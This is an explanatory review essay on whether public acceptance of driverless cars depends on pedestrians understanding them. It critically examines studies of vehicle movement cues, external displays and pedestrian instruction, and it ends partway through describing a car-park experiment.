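# Does Public Acceptance of Driverless Cars Depend on Pedestrians Understanding Them?

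## The claim and its terms

A driverless car does all the driving itself within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city. Research papers mostly use the term "automated vehicle" or "AV", and some also apply it to cars whose owner still sits at the wheel but has stopped driving. Pedestrians have to deal with these cars even if they never ride in one, and since the mid-2010s researchers have run hundreds of studies on how they do so.

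The usual starting point is a pedestrian at an unmarked crossing with no traffic light, as a driverless car approaches. If the car had a driver, she could look for a nod, a wave or eye contact. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, give narrow roads and parking lots as typical places where people settle who goes first in this way. Without a driver, she can still see whether the car slows, how early it brakes, and whether it stops well back or edges forward. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 620 publications, report that movement remains pedestrians' main source of information, and that early trials found much the same when the car seemed to have no driver. So losing the driver's signals probably reduces her ability to sort out an ambiguous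 case more than her ability to tell that a car is stopping.

Pedestrians now routinely meet driverless cars in some cities. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 US cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). The Star's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) describes a boom in China too, and trials in several European capitals. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, and 47.9% of its miles there in the third quarter had no rider aboard, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). A pedestrian who looks through the windscreen will therefore often see nobody.

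### The chain from signal to acceptance

Many researchers hold that the public will accept driverless cars only if pedestrians can understand and predict them. Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023) argue in *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* that the cars need "the trust of all road users" before people will accept them, and that to earn it they must give pedestrians the information to predict correctly what the car will do next. Liu, Hirayama and colleagues (2020) argue in *What Timing for an Automated Vehicle to Make Pedestrians Understand* that the public often does not accept the cars because it does not trust them, and that it does not trust them because it fears not knowing what the car is about to do. Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019) state at the start of *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* that pedestrians' acceptance "depends on" their trust.

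All three papers open with the claim, citing earlier work, as the reason for doing a study. The studies themselves looked more narrowly at pedestrians' responses. Liu and colleagues recorded where pedestrians looked and how safe they felt, Jayaraman and colleagues measured trust and crossing behaviour in virtual reality, and Bonneviot and colleagues asked 731 people in an online survey how they would feel and act when crossing.

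Put in order, the argument is a chain:

vehicle state → signal → mental model → trust → acceptance

Vehicle state is what the car is doing or about to do, including whether it is driving itself, has detected someone, or will yield. A pedestrian cannot see most of this. A car that slows because it has detected her looks much like one that slows for a pothole. Instead, she gets a signal, which can reach her in two ways.

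Movement cues are the information pedestrians get from a car's speed, distance, braking and stopping position. The review *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) ranks distance and time to collision (how long the car would take to reach the pedestrian if it kept going) above the other cues, and reports that pedestrians tend to rely more on distance. This is slightly worrying, because a faster car at the same distance arrives sooner.

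An external display is any light, text, symbol or sound on the outside of the car that shows others the car's state. Researchers call it an external human-machine interface, or eHMI. Waymo has tried a display dome on the roof, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show a car is driving itself. Most of the Chinese fleets with public documentation seem to run without any external display, according to Tran and colleagues, who find no agreement among researchers on whether the cars need one.

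A mental model is a person's lasting beliefs about how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. A pedestrian's mental model might include the belief that driverless cars always stop for someone standing at the kerb, which may be false. A mental model is accurate if its predictions match what the car does, including when the car's signals fail.

Much of this research borrows its definition of trust from John Lee and Katrina See, who studied how people rely on automation: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Jayaraman and colleagues use it, as do Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*. At a crossing, trust is the pedestrian's attitude that the car will help her reach the other side. The definition needs both uncertainty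 and vulnerability. If she knew for certain that the car would stop, or if a collision could not hurt her, she would have no need to trust it.

Trust in this sense is an attitude, and people's decisions to cross don't always reflect it. Someone who is late for a train may step out in front of a car she does not trust, and someone who trusts the car completely may wait because she is on the phone. Jayaraman and colleagues stress this distinction because earlier studies had often used willingness to cross, or crossing speed, as a measure of trust. They note that workload, awareness of the situation and the surroundings also affect what people do.

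Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the car or its signals can do. Overtrust is more trust than those abilities justify, and distrust is less. According to Hensch and colleagues, a pedestrian who distrusts a display makes too little use of a signal that could help her, while one who overtrusts it focuses on the signal and gives too little attention to how the car is moving.

Bonneviot and colleagues note that other researchers, unlike Lee and See, treat trust as a feeling, a set of expectations or a motivational state. They also regard trust and distrust as distinct but linked, whereas many researchers put them at two ends of one scale. If Bonneviot and colleagues are right, a display could raise a pedestrian's trust without changing her distrust, and a questionnaire with a single trust scale would miss this.

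Acceptance is the most troublesome word in the chain because papers use it in three senses. It can mean liking a display, as when Hensch and colleagues define it as a user's direct attitude towards a system, in their case a light in the windscreen. It can also mean being willing to cross in front of the cars, or supporting their use on public roads. The claim seems to be about this last sense, which is also what a city council or a car company wants to know about. One person can accept the cars in some senses but not others. A taxi driver may cross in front of robotaxis without worrying and find their displays quite well designed, but still sign a petition to get them off her street because they compete with her for passengers.

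### From seeing the car to stepping off the kerb

Hailong Liu, Takatsugu Hirayama and their collaborators, who began the work at Nagoya University in Japan, give the most explicit account of how a pedestrian gets from signal to decision. They call it the cognition-decision-behaviour model. *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI* (Liu and Hirayama, 2023) contains the fullest version.

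The pedestrian first perceives the car's position, distance and speed, and any display on it. She then comprehends what it is doing and why ("it is slowing down for me"). From that she projects what it will do next ("it will stop before it gets here, and it will stay stopped until I am across"). Psychologists call these steps together situation awareness.

She then checks the predicted behaviour for hazards, partly by comparing it with her past experience, and arrives at a subjective risk, the degree to which she feels threatened. She compares this with the level of risk she is prepared to accept, a step taken from risk homeostasis theory, the idea that people adjust their behaviour to keep subjective risk near a level they tolerate. She takes the riskier option and crosses if her subjective risk is below the acceptable level, and becomes more careful, waiting or slowing down, if it is above.

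The mental model affects comprehension and projection. Liu and colleagues define it as the long-term knowledge a person builds up through experience. It provides the background for her situation model, which is her understanding of a particular car at a particular moment. Suppose two people watch the same driverless car slow down at the same distance. One believes that such cars stop for anyone near the kerb, so she projects a full stop. The other has heard that their sensors work badly in rain, and it is raining, so she does not project a full stop, feels more at risk and stays put.

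An early version of the model, in *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians* (2020), also has a loop. A pedestrian who does not understand what the car is going to do goes back to the perceiving step and watches the car until she believes she has understood.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this in an experiment with 13 participants in their twenties, who walked across or towards the path of a robotic wheelchair moving at no more than a metre a second. Sometimes an experimenter rode it. Sometimes it went along its route empty, and an experimenter with a concealed remote control made it give way, which the participants did not know. This is a small-scale cousin of the hidden-driver study, an experiment in which a concealed human drives a car that participants believe is driverless. (Papers also call it a Wizard-of-Oz study. In one, which Jayaraman and colleagues describe, the driver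 wore a car-seat costume.)

An eye tracker recorded how long participants looked at the wheelchair. When nobody was riding it, the median was 2.2 seconds in encounters where they said they had fully understood its intention and 4.5 seconds where they said they had not understood much. With a rider, the medians were about 1.7 and 3.1 seconds. This fits the loop but does not establish it, since a longer encounter gives a person more time both to look and to start wondering. Liu and Hirayama cite further support for the order of the steps from a separate study of encounters with autonomous personal mobility vehicles. That study used causal discovery, a family of statistical methods that infer the direction of cause from patterns in data. These methods rely on assumptions about other possible causes, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment that changes one step and measures the effect on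 the next.

The model ends when the pedestrian decides whether to cross. It does not include support for driverless cars on public roads. Liu and colleagues add that link in their introduction, where they say that better feelings about the cars can increase social acceptance. The acceptable level of risk is also separate from the pedestrian's mental model. A father with a pushchair and a teenager alone might understand and trust the car equally but accept different levels of risk, so that only the teenager crosses.

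### Feeling that one understands, and being right

The model does not require the pedestrian's beliefs to be true, because the loop stops when she believes she has understood. If a mistaken mental model leads her to predict that the car will stop when it won't, her felt risk falls just as it would if she were right, so she steps out.

An accurate mental model is different from felt understanding, which is a person's own rating of how well they understand or can predict the car. Felt understanding is much easier to measure, and it is what most of the questionnaires measure. In experiments on a closed parking level at Toyota Stadium, Liu and his colleagues asked participants whether the car's intention was easy to understand and whether its behaviour was easy to predict. A participant can answer "strongly agree" to both and still be wrong about the car. To test whether someone's understanding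 is accurate, a researcher has to ask what the car will do next, or under what conditions it would do something else, and then check the answer.

Liu and colleagues give a good example of the gap. A car stops and its display reads "you go first". The pedestrian understands the words, but she may have no idea when the car shows that message, how far its sensors reach, or how long it will wait before it moves off. Her felt understanding could be high because the message is plain, while her mental model is nearly empty. Most of the time this will not hurt her, since the car waits and she crosses. The difference shows when the car does something that contradicts its display, and several research groups have built experiments around that case.

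The claim could mean that acceptance depends on pedestrians feeling that they understand driverless cars, or on their understanding them accurately. If the feeling is enough, a car company could win acceptance with a friendly, reassuring display that taught people nothing true. If accuracy matters, the company has to help people learn when the car will stop and when it will not, and some of what they learn may put them off. Bonneviot and colleagues write of pedestrians predicting accurately, so they seem to mean accurate understanding, but their survey collected people's reports of their own feelings and behaviour.

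### What "depends on" could mean

When researchers write that acceptance depends on understanding, they could mean that understanding is necessary for acceptance, that it is one of several causes, or only that the two are correlated. The wording in the papers shifts between these claims, which require quite different evidence. To distinguish them, let A stand for supporting driverless cars on public roads and U for understanding the cars.

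If understanding is necessary, then P(A | not U), the probability that a person supports the cars given that they do not understand them, is close to zero. One could test this by finding out how many supporters have little idea how the cars behave. A sizeable group of such people would refute the claim without an experiment. Opinion polls could supply the evidence if pollsters ask about understanding as well as support, and also test it. A supporter with a confident but wrong mental model is a counterexample if the claim concerns accurate understanding, but not if it concerns felt understanding. Even if understanding is necessary, everybody might come to understand the cars and still not want them.

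If understanding is merely correlated with acceptance, then P(A | U) is greater than P(A | not U). A survey can show this correlation but not its cause. People who already like the cars may read about them, ride in them and rate their own understanding highly, in which case acceptance influences understanding. Or something else, such as living in a city full of robotaxis or liking new technology, may produce both. The correlation would still help predict who supports the cars, but it would give a company no reason to think that explaining the cars to people who don't would change their minds.

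If understanding (U) is one of several causes of acceptance (A), then P(A | do(U)) is greater than P(A | do(not U)), where "do" means that somebody brings about or prevents understanding, rather than observing who already has it. Testing this takes an experiment. Researchers would teach randomly chosen people how the cars behave, give the others the same time and attention without the content, and then ask everyone whether they support the cars on public roads. The comparison group is needed because a lesson from a friendly researcher may also reassure people, which could raise their support even if they understood nothing new. To show that understanding increases support by increasing trust, the researchers would also have to measure trust and check whether support changes with it.

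This last reading is, on its face, the most plausible of the three, and it is the one for which effect size matters. In the simplest version of the chain, every link is linear and nothing else connects signal clarity to acceptance, so the effect of clarity on acceptance is the product of the links. Suppose that one standard deviation of extra clarity improves the mental model by half a standard deviation, and that the mental model has the same effect on trust, and trust on acceptance. Most social scientists would consider each of these a good result, but the effect of clarity on acceptance would be only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 standard deviations. Good evidence for each link separately is therefore compatible with a rather small overall effect.

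A pedestrian's trust in a driverless car could also rise or fall without any change in her mental model of the car. Jayaraman and colleagues treat the traffic light as a separate source of information. A pedestrian who sees a red light can expect the car to stop because the law requires it, without knowing anything particular about the car. Hensch and colleagues use a framework in which part of a person's trust is dispositional, a fairly stable tendency to trust automation that she has before she encounters the car.

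## How pedestrians read a driverless car's movement and displays

A car has to slow down and stop anyway, so a company could make these movements easy for pedestrians to read without adding equipment.

Jayaraman and colleagues tested whether a driverless car's driving style affects how much pedestrians trust it. Thirty people, 28 of them college students, wore a headset and walked along a virtual street on a treadmill that let them go in any direction. To keep participants from thinking too hard about how they crossed, the researchers had them fetch three numbered balls, one at a time, from the far side of the road and put them in matching boxes, which took six crossings. Driverless cars with nobody inside came down both lanes at 15.6 metres a second (35 miles an hour).

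The three driving styles differed mostly in how soon the car reacted. A defensive car responded to a pedestrian 50 metres away, a normal one at 30 metres and an aggressive one at 10. The defensive and normal cars also slowed for someone waiting to cross. The aggressive car continued at full speed until the pedestrian stepped into its lane, then braked hard and stopped about a metre away. Every car stopped for a person in its path, but the researchers did not tell participants that. Each participant encountered all three styles twice, once at a crossing with a traffic light and once at one without, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 each time.

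The more aggressive people thought the driving was, the less they trusted the cars. They trusted the cars more at crossings with traffic lights, where aggressive driving also reduced their trust less. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute these results to uncertainty. Pedestrians are less sure what a car will do when it brakes late, and a traffic light removes much of that uncertainty however the car drives.

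The finding about aggressive driving is weaker than it looks, because the statistical model uses each participant's own rating of the car's aggressiveness instead of the driving style the researchers assigned. Those ratings correlated with trust at −0.47, whereas the assigned style, as the paper codes it, correlated at only −0.08. Late braking may well lower trust, but people who distrusted a car for some other reason may also have been readier to call it aggressive. The trust questionnaire also makes it harder to tell whether understanding leads to trust. One of its questions is about predictability, alongside others about qualities such as competence and dependability, so someone who feels able to predict the car scores higher on trust by definition. Some of the correlation between felt understanding and trust on a scale like this therefore comes from the questionnaire itself.

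Participants who trusted the cars more crossed closer to them, spent more time jaywalking, and looked less at approaching cars as they crossed in the normal and aggressive conditions. They also waited longer before crossing, which the researchers had not expected. Trust had no significant relationship with walking speed.

*From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) summarises several other experiments that looked at braking more directly. In one, Ackermann and colleagues asked people to press a button when they noticed a change in an approaching car's movement, and they noticed sooner when the car began braking early. In another, Fuest and colleagues had a virtual driverless car start braking either 25 or 16 metres away. Participants preferred the early braking but took longer to recognise that the car was giving way. Lau and colleagues give a plausible reason for such delays,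 which is that gentle braking changes a car's speed slowly, so pedestrians have to watch for longer before they can see the change.

The newest evidence comes from a real automated shuttle. Researchers from Chemnitz University of Technology and the Technical University of Berlin studied it on a campus in Chemnitz in July and August 2026. *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), a press release on the German science news service idw, gives their preliminary results. In one study, the researchers varied how the shuttle braked and how far from the pedestrian it stopped. Both substantially affected how people perceived the encounter.

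In the other study, the researchers simulated a shuttle that drove itself, had a human driver on board, or was steered remotely. They also varied its speed. Participants felt slightly less safe and less comfortable at higher speeds, though they rated the encounter as more efficient. Who or what was driving made no significant difference. The study could have been too small to detect one, and participants generally found the encounters safe and comfortable, which left less room for differences to show. But if the result holds up, people judge a driverless shuttle much as they judge any other shuttle, and a company would do better to improve the shuttle's braking than to worry about the lack of a driver.

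### Driving mode, detection and intention

An external display can show that the car is driving itself, that it has detected the pedestrian, or that it intends to yield. Most prototypes combine at least two of these messages, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes.

Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, tested a display that signalled both that a car was in automated mode and what it was about to do. They used a right-hand-drive Volvo with its real steering wheel hidden and a dummy one on the left, where Swedish pedestrians expect a driver. The person at the dummy wheel pretended to drive and sought eye contact in "manual" encounters, and read a newspaper in "automated" ones. A strip of lights along the top of the windscreen lit up in the middle to show automated mode. The lit section spread outwards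 when the car was about to yield and shrank back when it was about to set off.

Twenty-four people crossed in front of this car in a parking garage and rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5. When the car was approaching, the median rating was 5 with the apparently attentive driver, 3 with the newspaper reader and no lights, and 5 with the newspaper reader and the lights on. When the car was already standing still, the medians were 5, 4 and 5. When the car drove past before they reached the roadway, the lights made no significant difference, and participants explained that they felt in no danger from it.

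The newspaper probably accounts for some of the gap. Participants saw a person at the wheel paying no attention to the road, and the same group had found in an earlier study that a distracted-looking driver stresses pedestrians. That might be why these participants cared who was driving and the ones in Chemnitz did not, although a shuttle and a family car also differ in other ways.

Few participants understood the lights without an explanation. Most of the 24 noticed them during the practice rounds, but only a few connected them with the car's mode or intention until the researchers explained. In a smaller experiment with nine people at an imaginary zebra crossing, eight noticed the lights but could not work out what they were for. After a short explanation and a demonstration, all nine understood the signals about what the car was going to do, and seven understood the mode signal. The other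 two were confused about who was in control. Habibovic and colleagues did not measure trust on a scale, but one of the nine volunteered, "I trust the car more."

Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020), in *External HMI for self-driving vehicles*, compared combinations of the three kinds of information. Their 59 participants encountered a simulated driverless car, some at an intersection without signals and others in a parking lot. Each person saw the car with no display, with mode alone, with mode plus detection, with mode plus intention, and with all three. Every display made people feel safer and trust the car more than no display did, and most of the gain came from the mode light. Participants said it explained why nobody was steering.

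Adding a display of the car's intention made the car seem more transparent and intelligent, and participants reported feeling safer. Adding a detection display brought no further benefit and made traffic flow worse, and participants regarded it as an obvious gimmick. According to Lau and colleagues, the detection display followed pedestrians as they crossed, to imitate eye contact, and some found that it drew too much of their attention.

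People say they want to know whether a driverless car has seen them, yet a detection signal adds little, perhaps because they already infer detection when a car signals that it will yield just as they come into view. The lights in Habibovic and colleagues' parking garage study had no signal for detection, but participants said that the yielding signal showed the car had noticed them, and one described it as "almost like having eye contact with the driver". The inference is usually sound, but it can be wrong because the car may be yielding to somebody else.

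Lau and colleagues got a less favourable result for the mode light. At the German Aerospace Center's test track in Braunschweig, 43 people stood at the roadside while a Mercedes van approached at 30 kilometres an hour. In this hidden-driver study, the researchers blacked out the windows, fixed a fake antenna to the roof and told participants that the van drove itself. A cyan light band under the windscreen was off, glowed steadily to show automated mode, or glowed steadily and then pulsed to show that the van would yield. The van began braking either early, 27.5 metres from the pedestrian, or late and harder, at 20 metres, and stopped 7.5 metres away in both cases. The researchers explained the lights beforehand and asked participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was going to yield.

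Trust averaged 5.53 on a 7-point scale with the pulsing light, about 5.07 with no light, and 4.74 with the steady light. Lau and colleagues write in their abstract that people trusted the pulsing light more than no light, but that difference was not significant in their analysis. Participants rated the van's behaviour as less safe, and the encounter as less pleasant, with the steady light than with no light.

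The steady light probably did badly because participants had learned that a pulse meant yielding, so a band that glowed without pulsing could look like a refusal, even as the van slowed down. They also had little use for a signal that the van was driving itself. In Faas and colleagues' experiment, the mode light explained why the driver was missing, but in Braunschweig nobody could see through the windows, and the researchers had already told everyone that the van drove itself.

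The pulsing light and the way the van braked had more effect together than separately. The table gives mean trust and the average time at which people set off, measured from when the van was 27.5 metres away. Lau and colleagues measured from when the van began to brake, which made people seem to react faster to late braking. A van at 30 kilometres an hour takes 0.9 seconds to cover the 7.5 metres between the two braking points, so the late-braking times in the table include that extra time.

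| | No light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|
| Early braking | trust 5.14; set off at 3.06 s | trust 5.84; set off at 1.96 s |
| Late braking | trust 5.00; set off at about 2.84 s | trust 5.23; set off at about 1.98 s |

Without the light, braking early or late made no significant difference to trust, but with the pulsing light, people trusted the early-braking van significantly more. The light began to pulse at 27.5 metres whether the van braked early or late, and on average people set off about two seconds later in both cases. The late-braking van had been slowing for only about a second by then, so people appear to have been following the light. Seven participants set off before the late-braking van had started to brake, which was harmless here because the light was always right.

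In an online survey, Bonneviot and colleagues compared three whole interfaces, each showing several kinds of state. The first was a set of light bands on the car with arrows, pedestrian symbols and a countdown. The second was a talking avatar of a professional driver in a cap, shown on the windscreen. The third was a row of connected poles along the road, five metres apart, with traffic lights, loudspeakers and projectors. Respondents watched short videos and rated, from 1 to 6, how much they would trust the car to stop and how easy it would be to know if they could cross.

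| | Trust | Easy to know whether to cross |
|---|---|---|
| No interface | 3.36 | 3.29 |
| Light bands | 3.88 | 4.05 |
| Avatar | 4.00 | 4.29 |
| Roadside poles | 4.05 | 4.41 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, as one would expect if feeling that one understands the car leads to trusting it. But respondents always rated the car without an interface before the others, and the introduction told them that the survey was about devices meant to make crossing easier. Both the fixed order and the introduction could have raised the later scores. Distrust fell about as much as trust rose (0.73 and 0.64 for the avatar), so these results give little support to the researchers' view that trust and distrust are distinct.

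Respondents were keener to see the light bands than the avatar on future cars (6.76 against 6.46 out of 10), although they rated the avatar higher on trust and clarity. Liking a display is the narrowest sense of acceptance, and even here people did not simply prefer the one they found easier to understand.

The survey also included a dangerous case, in which a second car overtakes the stopped one while a pedestrian is crossing, and each interface flashes a red warning. Willingness to cross averaged between 3.35 and 3.49 on a scale whose midpoint is 3.5, so respondents were on average very slightly unwilling. This hardly supports Bonneviot and colleagues' conclusion that the average respondent would cross despite the warning. The scores are still high for a flashing danger sign, which suggests that some people were reassured by the presence of an interface and paid little attention to its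 message.

### Whether the cars need displays at all

Researchers still disagree about whether external displays are a gimmick or a necessity, the question Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou of Delft University of Technology asked in the title of a 2022 paper.

Sceptics of displays point out that pedestrians mostly manage without them. Habibovic and colleagues describe a hidden-driver study in which Rothenbücher and colleagues watched 67 encounters with an apparently driverless car. People generally behaved as they do around ordinary cars unless the car drove recklessly, for example by braking late. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) cites the argument of Moore and colleagues that displays could turn crossing the street into an "analytical process", in which people stop to decode signals they don't need. Moore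 and colleagues would leave routine encounters to the car's movement. Bonneviot and colleagues, who favour interfaces, cite a study by Schieben and colleagues that found displays useful only where there were no traffic lights or marked crossings.

Defenders of displays answer that a car's movement can mislead pedestrians. Habibovic and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that slows down before turning at an intersection. A pedestrian nearby may think it is slowing for her and step out. If she knew that the car turns on a light when it yields, the unlit light would warn her. Lau and colleagues add that movement is hardest to read at low speeds, because a car that is already crawling can't slow down much more. Drivers' gestures matter most today in parking lots and on narrow streets, where cars move slowly, so losing the driver should cause the most trouble where movement is hardest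 to read.

Wilbrink and Oehl (2026) write in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* that human drivers slow early, adjust their speed a little or edge forward in ways that pedestrians recognise as social cues, whereas driverless cars typically brake later and more smoothly, for efficiency. This difference is worth addressing, but not necessarily with lights, since a company could also program the car to brake more like a considerate driver.

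Much of the disagreement is about what displays are necessary for. The evidence favours the sceptics, who say pedestrians can cross without them. Effects on when people start to cross are mixed. Lau and colleagues, who told participants to go as soon as they recognised that the van would yield, found that they set off about a second sooner with the pulsing light, while Faas and colleagues found no significant difference. The defenders have a lot of evidence that displays make people feel safer, although most of it comes from participants who had just had the display explained to them.

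The Braunschweig results are the most useful for a company choosing between better braking and a light. Early braking without a light produced an average trust score of 5.14 on a 7-point scale, and late braking with a pulsing light produced 5.23, so the light roughly made up for worse braking on this measure. Early braking with the light reached 5.84. It is hard to say whether the extra 0.6 of a point makes a display necessary, because Lau and colleagues did not include a van with a visible human driver for comparison. Habibovic and colleagues did include one, and their lights brought felt safety back up to the level of the human driver, but their comparison without lights was a vehicle with a man or woman behind a newspaper.

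### Several cars, several kinds of road user

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one pedestrian and one vehicle. On a busy street, a pedestrian may see several driverless cars at once, and each might be yielding to that pedestrian, another pedestrian or a cyclist.

Tran and colleagues' 2024 review covers 54 papers that discuss encounters involving more than one car or pedestrian. Only 16 of them report experiments on such encounters, and only one of those took place on public roads. The most common worry, raised in 30 of the 54, is that a pedestrian cannot tell whom a signal is for. Some evidence suggests that this matters. In one experiment in the review, a yielding display made people more willing to cross even when the car was yielding to somebody else. The display was truthful and participants knew what it meant, but they drew a false conclusion from it. In another study, most participants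 noticed a car's light but did not think it was for them, although nobody else was there.

On a road with several lanes, a driverless car can signal only what it will do, not what other cars will do. Eisma and colleagues, in another study in the review, found that people understand "Walk" more quickly than "Braking" because the instruction spares them a step of reasoning. But a pedestrian who obeys "Walk" may step into the next lane in front of a human-driven car that is not going to stop. Design guidance, including a 2018 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, has therefore moved away from telling pedestrians what to do. Even accurate signals can slow people down. When Holländer and colleagues had each virtual car project its own crosswalk on the road, participants waited longer in the first lane for the second to clear.

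Two virtual-reality experiments from 2026 show how far the older results carry over. In *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026), 40 people aged 21 to 30 each took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver. As pedestrians, they stood beside traffic that was half driverless in the nearer lane and waited for a car to stop. Some trials included bystanders on the pavement, and in others a cyclist cut across their path. The driverless cars had either no display or a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed when the car was yielding.

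Across the three roles, the light raised average trust from 2.97 to 3.72 on a 5-point scale and perceived understanding from 3.11 to 3.93. The gains did not differ significantly between roles, or between empty and busy scenes. Cyclists trusted the cars less than pedestrians did. Colley and colleagues attribute this to cyclists' higher speed and longer braking distance, and perhaps to the slow brakes on the simulator's bicycle.

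Even on a busier street, people felt they understood the car better with the light, but they did not set off any sooner. Some participants complained that the light came on too late, and Colley and colleagues accept that a light that starts only once the car has stopped only confirms what people can already see. The rise in felt understanding may therefore be mostly reassurance. The experiment also cannot show that people understand the light without an explanation. According to the method section, participants were not told what the light meant, but the instructions in the appendix told them that the strip would blink when the car intended to let them cross.

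Wilbrink and Oehl tested 40 people in a harder situation, at the edge of a virtual shared space, a street where cars and pedestrians mix without marked crossings. One driverless car approached from the left and another from the right, each followed by two ordinary cars. Either both driverless cars yielded, only one did, or neither did. There were four display conditions: no display, a light band on the car that pulsed when it was yielding, smart glasses that drew the car's path on the road and a white line where it would stop, and the light band and glasses together.

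When both cars yielded, the light band had the same effects as in simpler experiments. People set off 1.2 seconds sooner than with no display, felt safer (5.25 against 4.40 out of 7) and found the task less demanding. When only one car yielded, or neither did, the light band still helped people feel safe and feel that they understood the cars, but it no longer reduced mental effort. This is probably because a pedestrian facing one pulsing car and one steadily glowing car has to check both and remember which is which.

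The glasses reduced effort in every case, and people rated them above the light band for safety and understanding. Some of the understanding scores exceed the top of the scale the paper describes, so only their order is safe to use. The glasses did better partly because they also showed where the car was heading and exactly where it would stop. Wilbrink and Oehl displayed these cues only for the cars that mattered to the participant, so participants did not have to work out whom a signal was for. Few people own such glasses, and Wilbrink and Oehl warn against making safety information depend on them.

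Neither experiment tested whether participants could correctly say which car would stop, or for whom. The gains in felt understanding persisted in traffic, but these studies don't show whether people's mental models became more accurate. The older experiment, in which people responded to a signal meant for someone else, is a reason to doubt that they did.

### Lamps that mark driving mode

The display closest to ordinary use is the simplest, a lamp that shows only that the car is driving itself. Mercedes-Benz announced in December 2023 that California and Nevada had approved its turquoise lamps. California's approval covered test cars for two years, and Nevada's covered production cars from the 2026 model year. Both approvals applied only to Mercedes-Benz and did not require other companies to fit the lamps.

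Designers choose a display's colour mostly by elimination. Habibovic and colleagues ruled out red because the law prohibits it on the front of a car, green because traffic lights use it, blue because emergency vehicles do, and amber because service vehicles do, and settled on a yellowish white. The later German experiments used cyan, which is close to Mercedes's turquoise.

A mode lamp makes most sense on a car like Mercedes's, whose owner stays in the driver's seat while the car drives. If someone sees that driver watching a film, they can learn from the lamp that the car does not need his attention at that moment. On a robotaxi, pedestrians can often see that the seat is empty. Faas and colleagues' participants still found the explanation reassuring, but the lamp cannot help pedestrians tell whether the car will stop.

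## Does teaching people the car's signals raise their trust?

In most of the experiments where a display raised trust, the researchers had also told participants what the display meant, so it is hard to separate the effect of the display from the effect of knowing about it. To test whether understanding the car better raises trust, researchers have to keep the car the same and change what the pedestrian knows. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe did this in a closed-off underground car park at Toyota Stadium in Japan for their 2021 paper, and Liu and Hirayama published a fuller analysis in 2023.

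### Twenty crossings in a car park

The 32 participants, aged 23 to 68, imagined that they had parked at a shopping centre and were walking to the lift. On each crossing, a Toyota Prius approached their path at about walking pace, stopped at a line between two pylons and waited until they were across. For this hidden-driver study, the researchers used a left-hand-drive car, hid the real driver behind mirror film on the left and fitted a dummy wheel on the right, where Japanese cars usually have the steering wheel.

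Everyone crossed five times in each of four conditions, always in this order:

1. Someone sat at the dummy wheel and, once the car had stopped, waved the pedestrian across with an upturned palm.
2. The right-hand seat was empty, and a sign on the bonnet showed that the car was driving itself.
3. The seat was empty, and after the car stopped, a windscreen display showed the Japanese word *ugokimasen*, roughly "I will not move". When the pedestrian had crossed, the message blinked twice and the car drove off.
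4. The car behaved exactly as in the third condition, but participants had now had a lesson about the display.

After every crossing, participants rated six statements from 1 to 5. These covered how easy the car was to understand and predict, whether it seemed dangerous, and whether participants trusted it, felt relief or hesitated.

The researchers chose a message about the car's state partly to avoid liability for telling pedestrians to cross. They also wanted the message to be a little vague so that the lesson could clarify it. A pedestrian who sees "I will not move" for the first time might think the car has broken down and needs help. A lesson about a plainer display would probably achieve less.

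The 2021 paper gives the share of crossings after which participants chose "strongly agree":

| | Human driver | Driverless, no display | Driverless, with display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 59.4% | 22.5% | 54.4% |
| Trusted the car | 60.0% | 21.3% | 39.4% |

Removing the driver lowered participants' perceived understanding by 36.9 percentage points, and the display restored 31.9 of them, or about 86%. Trust fell by 38.7 points, and the display restored 18.1 of them, or about 47%. This difference is not surprising, because a pedestrian can know exactly what "I will not move" means and still not be sure that it's true.

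The size of that contrast depends on how one scores the answers, though, because counting only "strongly agree" treats "agree" the same as "strongly disagree". The percentages also come from 160 crossings per condition by only 32 people, and one person's five answers about the same car are likely to be similar. If each person's answers correlate at 0.8, the 160 answers carry about as much information as 160 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 38 independent ones.

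Liu and Hirayama's later analysis compares people instead of crossings. It uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected slightly for sample size. On understanding, the human driver's lead over the driverless car fell from 0.79 without the display to 0.16 with it, a drop of about 80%. On trust the lead fell from 1.02 to 0.42, or 59%, and on predictability from 0.91 to 0.39, or 57%. These percentages are rough, because each g is divided by its own standard deviation. Still, the lead shrank about as much on trust as on predictability, as one would expect if trust depends more on a pedestrian's sense of what the car will do next than on knowing what it is doing now.

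The human driver was also a demanding comparison, because that driver always waved people across. A driver who stopped and then looked down at a phone would presumably have scored lower, and the display might then have closed the whole gap.

### The lesson and what it changed

For the lesson, participants read a short document and then watched a demonstration from the side of the road. The document made five points:

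- The message appears once the car has detected the pedestrian and stopped.
- The message means that the car is not moving.
- After the pedestrian has crossed, the message blinks twice in two seconds.
- The blinking means that the car is about to leave.
- The display then goes dark and the car moves off.

Participants could ask questions, and the researchers checked that they had understood before the last five crossings.

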